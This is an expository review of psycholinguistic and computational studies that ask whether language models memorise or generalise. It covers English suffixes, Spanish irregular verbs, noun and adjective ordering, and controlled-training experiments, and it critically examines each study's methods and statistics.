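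This argument is limited because a language model might use a better kind of analogy than the one the researchers programmed, for instance by comparing words on many more features. The argument about GPT-J has the same limitation, since GPT-J's differences from the Minimal Generalization Learner are evidence against that learner's rules, which consider only the sounds of words, and not against all possible rules.

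### Whether people count words and models count occurrences

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers of English to choose between *-ity* and *-ness* for the same adjectives. Each person judged 100 adjectives, and each adjective received 11 judgements. The majority choice counted as the correct answer. They tested GPT-4 too, a much newer model than GPT-J. They couldn't get its probabilities, so they prompted it to choose between the two nouns.

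| Adjective ends in | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| *-ish* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| *-ive* | 72.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% | 70.0% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| *-ous* | 56.0% | 52.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 50.3% | 40.0% |

The type-based analogical model matched people best. GPT-J did worse than all four cognitive models on both variable endings, and GPT-4 did worse still. The researchers argue that people and language models both use analogy but weight words differently. They say *manipulativeness* is one word in a person's mental dictionary, however often the person has heard it, while a language model gives it as much weight as 1,544 separate examples. In the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, senior author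 Janet Pierrehumbert says that this lack of abstraction probably helps explain why models need so much more text than people do.

However, people hardly agreed about these words. The agreement scores in the preprint imply that two annotators chose the same ending for only about 53% of the adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, compared with roughly 50% to 52% if they had ignored the word itself. A different group of 11 people would have produced a different majority for many of the adjectives. The highest agreement a model could be expected to reach must therefore be low, and a poor score may reflect that limit more than the model itself.

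The type-based analogical model has the best score in the *-ive* row, about 76%. Annotators chose *-ity* for *-ive* adjectives about 60% of the time. If they had done so at random, regardless of the word, the majority of 11 annotators would have favoured *-ity* for about 76% of the adjectives, and a program that always answered *-ity* would have scored the same as the model. The model's success on *-ive* is therefore no evidence that people compare new words with individual stored ones.

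For adjectives ending in *-ous*, annotators chose *-ity* 52.5% of the time. This fits the token counts better than the type counts, since most of the distinct nouns end in *-ness*. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their model chose *-ness* too often for these adjectives. They suggest that some people may treat *-osity* as a single ending, and that their annotators, who were all university-educated, may use English differently from the writers of much of the Pile.

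GPT-4's results are even harder to interpret. With only 50 words, 40% and 44% aren't reliably different from guessing. It's also unclear whether token frequency was responsible. In the preprint, Hofmann and colleagues compare GPT-4 directly with the cognitive models. On *-ous*, it matched the token-based analogical model 80% of the time and the type-based one 64%, as their explanation predicts. On *-ive*, it matched the four models only 40% to 50% of the time, so none of them explains its choices. Switching from comparing probabilities to asking a question may also have contributed, because Kauf and colleagues found that the two methods can give very different results for the same model.

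A second experiment compared people's ratings of how familiar words seem with GPT-J's log-probabilities for those words. People find a rare word like *precancellation* familiar because they know its parts. Among 2,835 words that are rare in the Pile, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar than the rest, but GPT-J gave those words slightly lower log-probabilities. Across a larger set of 19,320 words, frequency explained 37% of the variation in people's ratings and 75% of the variation in GPT-J's log-probabilities.

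This contrast doesn't show that GPT-J fails to recognise the parts of words, because the researchers asked people how familiar a word was but measured how likely GPT-J was to produce it. That likelihood should be low for any rare word, whether or not GPT-J recognises its parts. A fair comparison would require asking GPT-J how familiar a word is or asking people to estimate how often it occurs.

Other research better supports the claim about people. *The ubiquity of frequency effects in first language acquisition*, a review, reports some evidence that patterns found in many different words are more likely to spread to new ones. A single very common form seems to have little influence. For example, children constantly hear *said* but don't use *pled* as the past tense of *play*.

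People may not ignore tokens altogether, though. In *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, participants learned two plural endings in an invented language. Those who learned the language perfectly had a slight preference for an ending they had seen on eight nouns over one they had seen on four. They also slightly preferred an ending whose four nouns differed in frequency to one whose four nouns were equally frequent. Both endings in the second comparison had the same number of types, so only the token counts can explain that preference.

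### Spanish verbs and the share of irregulars in training

Hofmann and colleagues worked with a single model and its training corpus. Changing the training data is a more direct way to find out what a model's choices depend on. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2025) does this with an irregular pattern in Spanish. The verb *salir* ("to leave") has the stem *salg-* in *salgo* ("I leave") and in all forms of the present subjunctive, such as *salgas*. The other present forms have *sal-*, as in *sales* ("you leave"). About 7% of Spanish verbs follow this pattern, and neither their sound nor their meaning explains why.

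In 2015, Andrew Nevins and colleagues published an experiment in which 107 Spanish speakers saw two forms of a made-up verb and supplied a third. For example, they saw *lluso* ("I lluse") and *llutes* ("you lluse") and had to fill in the subjunctive. The irregular pattern reuses the stem of *lluso*, and people followed it in only 33% of their answers.

Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues gave the same verbs to small transformers, the kind of network that modern language models use. They had trained the transformers from scratch on 39,435 examples of Spanish verb forms, in three versions with different shares of irregular verbs. People's preference is a single figure, because researchers can't vary the Spanish that people grew up with.

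| | Answers with the irregular stem | Regular answers for each irregular one |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 1.86 |
| Model, 10% irregular verbs | 49% | 0.92 |
| Model, 50% irregular verbs | 44% | 0.91 |
| Model, 90% irregular verbs | 43% | 0.75 |

The researchers conclude that the models preferred irregular forms more as the share of irregular verbs in training grew, while people consistently favoured regular forms. The last column only weakly supports the claim about the models. Raising the share of irregular verbs from 10% to 50% changed almost nothing, so the trend depends on the version with 90%. When the researchers averaged the preferences by verb instead of by model, the three versions were nearly identical. The share of answers with the irregular stem fell as irregular verbs became more common in training.

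The experiment also doesn't show that people ignore frequency, because the great majority of Spanish verbs are regular and a speaker who followed type frequency would also favour regular forms. If anything, people's answers fit the language's statistics better than those of the model trained on a roughly natural mix, which used a rare pattern much more freely than Spanish speakers did.

Similarity had a clearer effect. In the versions with 10% and 50% irregular verbs, the models were more likely to use the irregular stem when a made-up verb sounded like a real irregular one. This would be expected if the models used analogy. The researchers found no such effect in people, but they had only about 750 human answers, compared with roughly 8,000 for each version of the model. Nevins and colleagues had also invented stem changes that don't occur in real Spanish verbs, which made analogy difficult.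 In a similar Italian study, where people chose between two forms, about 60% preferred the irregular one. The task may therefore explain much of the gap between people and models.

The basic result holds for other network designs. In a follow-up by the same team, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), five designs produced the irregular stem in 43% to 49% of their answers when 10% of the training verbs were irregular, and in 32% to 42% when 90% were. Showing a network more verbs with a pattern evidently doesn't make it extend the pattern to new ones. These networks learned from lists of verb forms, so the result may not apply to a language model trained on the same verbs in ordinary sentences.

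## Word order in "bread and butter" and "big black box"

English speakers say "bread and butter" and almost never "butter and bread", although both mean the same thing. They may remember the phrase as a whole, or they may follow a general preference, such as putting the shorter word first. Either explanation could also account for why "big black box" sounds better than "black big box".

Word order is useful for studying memorisation because these combinations range from ones everyone has met thousands of times to ones nobody has ever written. Researchers can therefore test how a preference for one order changes as a combination becomes more familiar, which they could not do with the made-up adjectives tested on GPT-J.

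One study of noun pairs concluded that models rely only on the word orders in their training text, while a study of adjectives concluded that models also generalise to pairs that did not appear there.

### How people order two nouns

Linguists call phrases like "bread and butter" binomials. Morgan and Levy (2016), in *Abstract knowledge versus direct experience in processing of binomial expressions*, measured two possible influences on their order. The first is the observed order, which is how often a corpus has the pair in one order rather than the other. The second is a general preference, calculated from properties of the two words. They started from 20 constraints that linguists had proposed and kept the seven that best predicted the order of several hundred pairs in a sample of text:

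| The word that tends to come first | Example |
|---|---|
| The one with the more general meaning | boards and two-by-fours |
| The one closer to the speaker, such as a living thing | deer and trees |
| The more powerful one | clergymen and parishioners |
| The earlier one in a sequence | achieved and maintained |
| The more frequent one | bride and groom |
| The one with fewer syllables | abused and neglected |
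| The one with stress on its last syllable | abused and neglected |

For a pair of words A and B, each constraint has the value 1 if it favours A first, −1 if it favours B first, and 0 if it doesn't apply. A logistic regression gives each constraint a weight w and turns the total into a probability:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇x₇)))

This score predicted the usual order of 30 of 42 common pairs (71%). It also comes from a corpus, but it reflects a pattern across hundreds of pairs, each counted once, so the frequency of any single pair hardly matters. The two measures sometimes conflict. For example, the general preference puts men before women, but "ladies and gentlemen" is the conventional order.

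Morgan and Levy then asked 75 people which order sounded more natural for those 42 common pairs and for 42 new ones, such as "bishops and seamstresses". None of the new pairs appeared in either order in Google's collection of nearly 500 billion words from books. People's choices for the new pairs followed the general preference. Both that preference and the observed order predicted their choices for the common pairs, but the observed order predicted them better.

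A second experiment measured how quickly 400 people read the same phrases. They read new pairs faster in the generally preferred order. With common pairs, only the observed order had a significant effect on reading time.

Most pairs are neither new nor very common. In *Productive knowledge and item-specific knowledge trade off as a function of frequency* (Morgan and Levy, 2024), the same researchers found that the rarer a pair is, the less people rely on their experience with it. But experience still had some influence on pairs that occur less than once in ten million words. A college-age English speaker has met at most about 350 million words, according to an estimate cited in the 2016 paper, and so would have come across such a pair no more than 35 times.

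### Models and the order they have seen

If language models order nouns as people do, the general preference should affect their choices too, especially for rare pairs. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested this on 594 pairs. They used eight models, from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Llama-3 70B, with 70 billion. Each model received the words "Next item:", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible continuations, such as "bread and butter" and "butter and bread". They took the logarithm of the ratio, with the alphabetical order on top, and fitted a regression for each model:

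log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × general + β₂ × observed + β₃ × frequency + β₄ × (frequency × general) + β₅ × (frequency × observed)

"General" is the score from the constraints, and "observed" is the share of the pair's occurrences in Google's n-grams that are in alphabetical order. Both run from −0.5 to 0.5, so their coefficients are comparable. "Frequency" is the logarithm of how often the pair occurs in either order, measured from the average. The last two terms let the effects of "general" and "observed" vary with frequency. A model that behaved like people would have a positive β₁ and a negative β₄, because the general preference would matter most for rare pairs.

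| Model | Effect of observed order (β₂) | Effect of general preference (β₁), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.62 | −0.52 (−1.81 to 0.69) |
| OLMo 1B | 4.36 | 0.69 (−0.33 to 1.79) |
| GPT-2 XL | 5.34 | −0.89 (−2.17 to 0.29) |
| Llama-2 7B | 3.07 | 1.11 (−0.40 to 2.91) |
| OLMo 7B | 5.37 | −0.86 (−1.88 to 0.11) |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.64 | 0.23 (−0.92 to 1.42) |
| Llama-2 13B | 5.25 | 0.32 (−0.72 to 1.38) |
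| Llama-3 70B | 5.00 | 0.10 (−0.63 to 0.85) |

The observed order had a large effect in every model. For pairs of average frequency, the odds of the alphabetical order in Llama-3 70B were about 150 times higher if the pair always occurs in that order than if it never does. In seven of the eight models, this effect was clearly stronger for more common pairs. The general preference had no reliable effect in any model, and there was no sign that it mattered more for rare pairs. Houghton and colleagues conclude that only experience with the particular pair drives the models' choices.

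The observed orders came from Google's n-grams, not from the models' own training text. This matters less here than it did for agents and patients, where error in the corpus proxy could make copying look like abstraction. The same kind of error would tend to create a false effect of general preference here, but the researchers found no such effect.

Error in the general preference score is a bigger problem. The score predicts the wrong order for about three in ten common pairs, so it only roughly measures what speakers prefer. If a model had learned somewhat different preferences, the regression could miss most of their effect.

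The intervals also differ in how much they rule out. For Llama-2 7B, the interval for the general preference reaches 2.91, almost as large as the effect of the observed order. For the other seven models, even the top of the interval is less than half of that effect. However, these figures are for pairs of average frequency, and people rely on general preferences mainly for rare pairs. For GPT-2, the interval for β₄ runs from −0.66 to 0.86. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the effect of the general preference could be about 2 points higher for a pair 20 times rarer than average. The regression therefore provides little evidence about how GPT-2 handles the rarest pairs.

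### Rare for a person, familiar to a model

A word pair that a person rarely hears may appear many times in a model's training text. Houghton and colleagues mention "alibis and excuses", which a college-age speaker would have heard only once. If it occurs once in 350 million words, it would appear about 22 times in GPT-2's 7.7 billion words of training text and about 2,900 times in a corpus of a trillion words.

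A simple invented learner shows why this matters. Suppose it starts with a general preference g for putting A first, and treats that preference as worth k encounters with the pair. After n real encounters, of which n_AB had A first, its estimate is:

P(A before B) = (k × g + n_AB) / (k + n)

Let g be 80% and k be 10, and suppose that the pair actually has A first only 30% of the time. On average, the learner would then arrive at these estimates:

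| Learner | Encounters with the pair | Estimated chance of A first |
|---|---|---|
| Person who has never met the pair | 0 | 80% |
| College-age speaker | 1 | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 22 | 46% |
| Model trained on a trillion words | 2,900 | 30% |

All four learn in the same way and start with the same general preference, but the last one looks as if it has only memorised the order. Its training also rewards this, because the best possible next-word predictor would match the proportions in which the two orders of each familiar pair appear in text, leaving nothing for a general preference to explain. A null result in a very large model is therefore weak evidence that it never learned the preference.

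GPT-2 is a better test, because at 22 encounters the invented learner is still far from the observed proportion. GPT-2 showed no effect of general preference either, which supports Houghton and colleagues' conclusion. But the choice of k was arbitrary, and most of the 594 pairs are presumably more common than "alibis and excuses".

The main limitation, which Houghton and colleagues acknowledge, is that their study can't distinguish a model that never learned the general preferences from one that learned them but doesn't use them for pairs it has seen. In the second case, memory would have to override the general preference. If the two simply added up, as a rule and a memory for particular nouns might in GPT-J, the regression should have shown a sizeable general preference. Overriding is plausible, since people reading common pairs showed no significant effect of general preference either.

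Small models trained on edited text still tend to put short phrases before long ones after verbs like *give*, which is further evidence that models can learn such preferences. The researchers planned to test new noun pairs on OLMo, whose training text is public, to see whether it had learned any preference at all.

One model in the study, a compressed version of Llama-2 13B, did show an effect of general preference, but the model was broken. It slightly preferred "error and trial" to "trial and error", and when the researchers asked it to describe a dream house, it repeated "a big, old house" over and over. The original version strongly preferred "trial and error" and showed no effect of general preference, so the researchers left the compressed one out. An apparent sign of abstraction can therefore come from a model that has become worse at predicting text.

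### The direction of a preference and its strength

A model could match the corpus on which order is more common but not on how common it is. For example, it might give a 95% probability to an order that the corpus uses 70% of the time. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, measured both. They expressed 75 pairs of concepts, such as men and women, in eight languages, which gave 600 pairs of words. They then compared the preferences of six open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) with counts from large collections of web text.

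The models picked the more common order in 73% to 79% of cases, averaged over the languages. Their rankings of pairs by how strongly one order dominated correlated only moderately with the corpus rankings, at 0.48 to 0.60. The table shows four of the languages for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best averages. The last column is the average difference between the probability the model gave to an order and that order's share in the corpus.

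| Language | Same direction as the corpus | Rank correlation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92.0% | 0.905 | 8 points |
| English | 81.0% | 0.566 | 16 points |
| Turkish | 80.7% | 0.634 | 20 points |
| Arabic | 68.7% | 0.331 | 27 points |

Chinese looks easy partly because many of its pairs nearly always occur in one order. For these pairs, a model that very confidently prefers the right order will also be close to the correct strength of the preference.

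Yang and colleagues conclude that getting the direction of a preference right makes models look more faithful to usage than they are. This is correct, but the gap between their results on direction and strength doesn't show that the models use anything besides frequencies. Direction is easier to match, so any noisy copy of the corpus counts would do better on it than on strength.

The prompts may also have widened the gap. One of the four asked for the conventional order, another asked for the more common way to say the phrase, and a third began "People always say". If a model has learned that an order occurs 70% of the time, it should favour that order well over 70% of the time when asked for the usual one. The web counts are also only a proxy for the models' training text, and the researchers collected no human judgements.

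Llama-3.1-8B may also generalise across languages. Its preferences in one language usually matched that language's corpus best, but they also correlated substantially with the corpora of other languages. The researchers suggest that the model combines evidence from each language with tendencies that many languages share. However, the corpora also resemble each other. Showing that the model had generalised would require holding each language's own counts constant and testing whether counts from other languages still predicted its preferences.

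Yang and colleagues also tested whether the internal representations of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 contain information about how strong a preference is. They trained a linear predictor on these representations and tested it on concepts it had not seen. Its predictions correlated with the corpus at up to 0.576, so the model holds some information about strength. Part of this could just be information about the language, because the predictor covered all eight languages at once, and Chinese and Japanese orders are more one-sided than the others.

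### Pairs of adjectives the model hasn't read yet

Adjective order is also a matter of degree. "Large wooden box" is usually better than "wooden large box", but a speaker can say "Take a wooden large box, not a plastic one" to stress the contrast. Linguists have tried to explain the usual order by the adjectives' meaning, length, frequency and connection to the noun. In a study cited in *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026), the best combination of these factors accounted for only about 71% of human preferences.

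Jumelet and colleagues collected 9,396 sentences in which two adjectives come before a noun, from a mixture of Wikipedia, books and dialogue. They swapped the adjectives in each and compared the log-probabilities of the two versions. They counted the model as correct if it gave the original order the higher one. Most of their tests used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, the same corpus as GPT-J. They could therefore count each phrase in the actual training text and calculate a matching preference from the counts:

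model preference = log P(large wooden box) − log P(wooden large box)

corpus preference = log count(large wooden) − log count(wooden large)

The table compares Pythia-12B, the largest of the models, with these counts and with three other predictors. The subjectivity measure predicts that more subjective adjectives come first, as in "beautiful wooden box". The association measure predicts that the adjective most strongly associated with the noun stands next to it.

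| Predictor | Favours the original order | Correlation with Pythia-12B in context |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, with the preceding sentence | 91.7% | – |
| Pythia-12B, phrase alone | 88.1% | 0.67 |
| Counts of the two adjectives | 86.8% | 0.55 |
| Counts of the whole phrase | 76.7% | 0.48 |
| Subjectivity | 69.3% | 0.08 |
| Association with the noun | 62.4% | 0.20 |
| Frequency of each adjective | 55.2% | 0.13 |

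The model with context did better than the adjective counts by 4.9 points, or about 460 phrases. But the counts don't use the rest of the sentence. With only the phrase as input, the model did better by 1.3 points, or about 120 phrases.

Some of the help from context probably comes from verbatim memorisation. The first three sentences in the researchers' list of those where context made the biggest difference are from Shakespeare, Tolkien and a speech by Theodore Roosevelt. For Shakespeare's "busy giddy minds", the preceding words raised the model's preference for the original order from 1.9 to 26.2 on the log scale. That increase is hard to explain by a general preference for certain adjective orders, particularly as *busy* is a verb in that line, which the parser mislabelled. These are selected examples, so they don't show how much of the overall gain comes from quotations.

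Counts of adjacent adjectives predict the original order nearly as well as Pythia does, but that doesn't mean Pythia copies the counts. Two predictors can each be right about 87% of the time and be wrong about different phrases. The correlation between the counts and Pythia's preferences is 0.55, which accounts for less than a third of the variation in its rankings.

To find out whether Pythia could order pairs it had never read, the researchers first looked for pairs missing from the Pile. There were only 39 of them among the 9,396 phrases, too few to support a conclusion. Collecting more would have meant looking for very rare pairs, and then asking people which order was natural. They used Pythia's checkpoints instead. Because the order of the training text is known, they could work out what each saved copy of the model had already read:

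1. They went through the first 14,000 batches of training text, about 10% of the total, and recorded every time one of the adjective pairs occurred.
2. At each checkpoint, they kept the pairs whose swapped order had not yet occurred. They sorted these by whether the original order had occurred zero times, once, 2 to 10 times, or more often.
3. They tested the copy of the model saved at that checkpoint on each group.

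Suppose that "full athletic" first occurs in batch 3,000. The model saved after batch 2,000 has not seen the pair in either order, so its preference can't come from a count of that pair. The pair moves into the next group once the model has been trained on it. Earlier copies of a model can therefore provide many unseen pairs even when the finished model provides very few.

The researchers tested versions of Pythia with 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. On pairs that were not in the training text, the models chose the original order about 85% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. The models can't have been reproducing memorised test sentences, because any training text that included those sentences would also have included the pairs.

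Accuracy on unseen pairs fell later in training. The pairs still unseen at a late checkpoint are the rarest and probably the hardest, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models became worse at generalising. The same problem affects the comparison between unseen pairs and pairs that had occurred once, which had higher accuracy. When the researchers followed 27 pairs that occurred exactly once in the first 10% of training, they saw no clear jump in accuracy when the model read them.

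### What the 85% can and can't show

An unseen pair still consists of familiar words. A model that has never read "large wooden" may have read "big wooden" and "large plastic" many times, and could choose the order by analogy. It could also have simply learned how often each adjective comes first in a pair. If "large" usually comes first and "wooden" usually comes second, those frequencies alone give the right order. Jumelet and colleagues did not test how well such frequencies would predict the order of the unseen pairs, so their result rules out memory of the pair itself but is consistent with several kinds of generalisation.

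The model could also use the sentence before the phrase. When a nearby word such as *the* strongly influenced the choice, in 84.0% of cases that word occurred more often in the Pile before the first adjective than before the second, compared with 61.7% for all phrases. These word-pair counts may also explain some of the success on unseen adjectives.

The researchers write in the abstract that models generalise "robustly" to unseen combinations, but in the discussion they call the generalisation "limited" and say it exists alongside a strong reliance on the statistics of the text. "Robustly" suits an accuracy of 85% on pairs the model has never seen in training, though "limited" is also fair because the finished model has seen nearly all the pairs and its preferences follow their counts.

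Another weakness is that the study had no annotators and treated the order one writer or speaker had used as correct. Pythia-12B was wrong by this standard when it preferred "old wooden chairs" to the original "wooden old chairs", and "basic grammatical rules" to "grammatical basic rules". Most English speakers would probably prefer the model's order too, so its accuracy of 91.7% may underestimate how well it has learned people's preferences.

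For the same reason, the study can't show whether a model follows people when they disagree with the corpus. The Pile's adjective counts did not favour the original order in about 1,240 of the phrases. Annotators' judgements of those phrases would show how often Pythia followed people and how often it followed the counts. Jumelet and colleagues note that the detailed human data needed to compare memorisation and generalisation in people and models doesn't yet exist for adjective order.

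### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies mostly agree on familiar combinations. Houghton and colleagues found that the observed order predicted the models' choices of noun order, and Jumelet and colleagues found that counts largely predicted adjective order. The evidence of generalisation comes from adjective pairs the model had not yet read, and the noun study had no equivalent group.

They also set different requirements for generalisation. Jumelet and colleagues accepted any success on an unseen pair, whatever its cause. Houghton and colleagues looked for the influence of one score, based on seven constraints. Using the same approach on adjectives, they might well have found no generalisation there either, because Pythia's preferences hardly correlated with subjectivity and correlated only weakly with association with the noun. If Pythia orders adjectives by analogy with similar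 pairs, it could do well on unseen ones without following any of the constraints that linguists have proposed.

Adjectives probably also give a model more to generalise from. The 9,396 phrases contain only 2,341 different adjectives, so each occurs about eight times on average, and a common one like *big* appears with many others in a full corpus. Noun pairs are more idiosyncratic, as "ladies and gentlemen" shows, so even a learner that generalises well would have less reason to rely on a general preference about their order.

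Applying the checkpoint method to noun pairs would settle part of the dispute. If an early checkpoint preferred the generally favoured order of "alibis and excuses" before it was trained on the phrase, and later checkpoints moved towards the observed order, the model would have learned the preference and then overridden it. If the early checkpoints had no preference, Houghton and colleagues' conclusion would be much stronger.

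For adjectives, Jumelet and colleagues proposed removing from the corpus every sentence with two adjectives before a noun and training a new model on the rest. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) later did something similar in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*. They removed all noun phrases with more than one modifier, which would also include phrases like "these two boxes". Models of three sizes trained on the remaining text consistently preferred the orders that people prefer in experiments with invented languages. In those orders, the adjective is closest to the noun, the number is further away, and a word like *these* is furthest.

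The preferences were stronger for some kinds of modifier than for others. The researchers also checked whether the models were simply placing the modifiers most strongly associated with the noun next to it. That association reflected known patterns of modifier order but didn't explain the models' preferences. The models must have relied on other parts of the text, but which parts is still unknown.

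## Constructions missing from the training text

Counting how often a phrase occurs in a corpus can't show whether a model needed that phrase to learn the pattern behind it, because most phrases are related to others. A corpus with many examples of "a beautiful five days" probably also has many of "a few days", and a model could have learned the unusual phrase from the ordinary one. Its preferences would correlate with both counts whether or not it did.

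Researchers can separate memorisation from generalisation by editing the corpus. They delete every sentence that contains a construction, train a new model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on the full text. The models differ only in the edit and in chance variation between training runs, so any difference in behaviour larger than that variation is an effect of the edit. Counterfactual memorisation uses the same comparison for a single passage rather than a whole class of sentences.

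### Deleting, retraining and testing

The method, controlled training (many papers call it controlled rearing), usually goes as follows:

1. Detect the construction, using software that labels each word's part of speech or its grammatical relations.
2. Delete the sentences that contain it, or rewrite them, for instance in reverse order. Add other sentences if necessary, so that all the models train on about the same amount of text.
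3. Estimate how many examples the software missed, and offset them with a similar number of reversed ones.
4. Train models from scratch on the edited text, several times with different random starting weights.
5. Test them on new sentences by comparing the log-probability of one form with that of another.

Direct evidence for a construction consists of training sentences that contain it, and indirect evidence of other sentences that share some property with it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) takes this distinction from research on how children learn language, where indirect evidence means sentences from which a learner has to infer what is grammatical.

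If a model retrained without examples of a construction scores no better than chance on it, the model needed those examples. If it still does well, it must have learned the construction from other sentences, provided that all the examples were removed. A small drop in accuracy is weak evidence of this by itself, because accuracy would also drop little if the original model had never learned the construction.

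### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", although *a* doesn't usually go with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a model could learn this construction without seeing it. They trained small transformers on BabyLM, a 100-million-word corpus sized to match the amount of language a person could plausibly encounter.

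They wrote a search pattern for the construction and refined it until it matched 17 of 18 examples they had found by hand. It detected 2,448 cases in 11.5 million utterances, about 0.02%. They replaced these with an equal amount of other text from BabyLM.

The test phrases came from an earlier study in which 190 people had rated such sentences from 1 to 10. Misra and Mahowald kept those with ratings above 7 and dropped four that occurred in BabyLM, which left 2,027. Each phrase had four corrupted versions. One swapped the adjective and the number, and the others left out the article, the adjective or the number. Because these versions differ in length and wording, the researchers corrected the models' log-probabilities for both:

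score = [log P(phrase | preceding words) − log P(phrase from word frequencies alone)] / length

A model got an item right only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four corrupted versions.

| Training text | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | a beautiful five days | about 70% |
| All detected examples deleted | a beautiful five days | 47% |
| Examples rewritten as "five beautiful a days" | a beautiful five days | about 43% |
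| Examples rewritten as "five beautiful a days" | five beautiful a days | 37% |

Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin tosses in a row. That is too low, because the four comparisons share the same correct phrase. If all five scores were random, the correct phrase would score highest one time in five. The model's 47% is still far above 20%, so it had learned much of the construction from other sentences. Tables of 2-gram and 4-gram counts from the full corpus scored 0%.

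A model trained on more than 2,000 examples of the scrambled phrase "five beautiful a days" learned that order less well than another model learned the real construction, "a beautiful five days", without seeing any examples of it. The rest of English evidently helps a model learn the real construction but gives little help with the scrambled one.

A search that catches 17 of 18 cases would have missed about 144 examples in BabyLM. To test whether missed examples could affect the results, the researchers replaced 300 of the original phrases with scrambled ones, as if a filter for the scrambled order had missed that many. The results hardly changed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model might learn more from 300 examples of the real construction than from 300 scrambled ones if the rest of the language supports the real construction.

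People accept "a mere five days" more readily than "a beautiful five days", and they reject "a blue five pencils", because *blue* describes each pencil rather than the group. The model trained without examples of the construction also gave lower scores to phrases with adjectives like *blue*, so it must have learned something about how adjectives relate to groups from other parts of the corpus.

### Which related phrases helped

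To find out where the model learned the construction, Misra and Mahowald also deleted related phrases from the training text and measured how much the scores of the correct test phrases fell.

| Also deleted | Example | Sentences affected | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar phrases with another determiner | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | almost none |
| *A few*, *a couple* and similar | a few plums | 55,373 | large |
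| All measurements treated as a single unit | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | large |
| Enough sentences to make numbers as common as adjectives after *a* | – | 571,874 | large |

Deleting 571,874 random sentences did less damage than the three large edits, so losing text can't explain their effects. The results for "a few plums" and "6 months is" support the researchers' hypothesis that models learn rare constructions from more common ones. Both "6 months is a long time" and "a beautiful five days" treat a plural noun as one thing.

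The last row of the table suggests a much simpler explanation based on word frequency. In BabyLM, adjectives follow *a* or *an* about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, so a language model could prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days" without treating the five days as a unit. Evening out these frequencies also strongly affected the scores of a 4-gram model, although the other deletions mostly did not. The language model's success therefore probably came partly from this frequency difference and partly from something that short word sequences don't capture.

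Deleting related phrases had a much smaller effect when the researchers kept the original examples. A model trained on ordinary text may therefore rely mainly on direct evidence, even if it could have learned the construction without it.

### Fifteen grammatical patterns and two kinds of network

A result from a single rare construction may not hold for others. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes a broader experiment that Jumelet ran with Abhinav Patil and colleagues, using a method they called filtered corpus training. They wrote 15 filters for an English Wikipedia corpus and tested the retrained models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The table shows five of the filters.

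| What the filter removed | Test pair | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects that contain a prepositional phrase | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 18.50% |
| The test's verbs in the passive | Jeffrey's sons are insulted / smiled by Tina | 2.67% |
| *This*, *that*, *these* or *those* before an adjective and noun | Tracy praises those lucky guys / guy | 1.14% |
| Words like *ever* after *only* | Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 0.09% |
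| Words like *ever* in questions | Should I ever join? / I should ever join | 0.01% |

Each filter is meant to leave enough evidence in the training text to work out the answer. The filter in the first row removes subjects like "a sketch of lights" but keeps such phrases as objects, as in "She bought a sketch of lights". It also keeps sentences in which verbs agree with simpler subjects. A model has to combine these two kinds of evidence to choose *doesn't*. Other filters remove a construction only where it contains the words used in the test. The filter on passives, for example, keeps sentences in which people were *praised* or *arrested* but removes those in which anyone was *insulted*.

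The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of similar size. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can draw directly on any earlier word. The transformers were consistently better at predicting ordinary text. On the grammar test, however, filtering lowered accuracy only slightly for both kinds of network, and the drop was no smaller for the transformers. Getting better at predicting text therefore did not make a network better at handling constructions missing from its training text.

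Jumelet's interpretation of the small losses as evidence of sophisticated generalisation is reasonable for most of the patterns, but some of the models may never have learned the pattern. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five transformers of the same design on the unfiltered text. These scored about 94% on pairs like "those horses" and "that horses", but only 31% on questions with *ever* and 55% on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", where guessing would give 50%. Because the models did so poorly on the last two patterns without a filter, a small loss after filtering is not evidence of generalisation there. The filters for those two patterns also removed only about 0.01% of the text, or a few hundred sentences.

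### "Gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog"

Many English verbs of giving allow two word orders, a choice linguists call the dative alternation. "She gave the dog a bone" puts the recipient first, and "She gave a bone to the dog" puts the thing given first. Both orders are grammatical, so a model can't be marked wrong for choosing either, but people do have preferences. They tend to put the shorter phrase first, which is why "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" sounds much better than "She gave the boy who signed up for class it". They also tend to mention people and animals before things.

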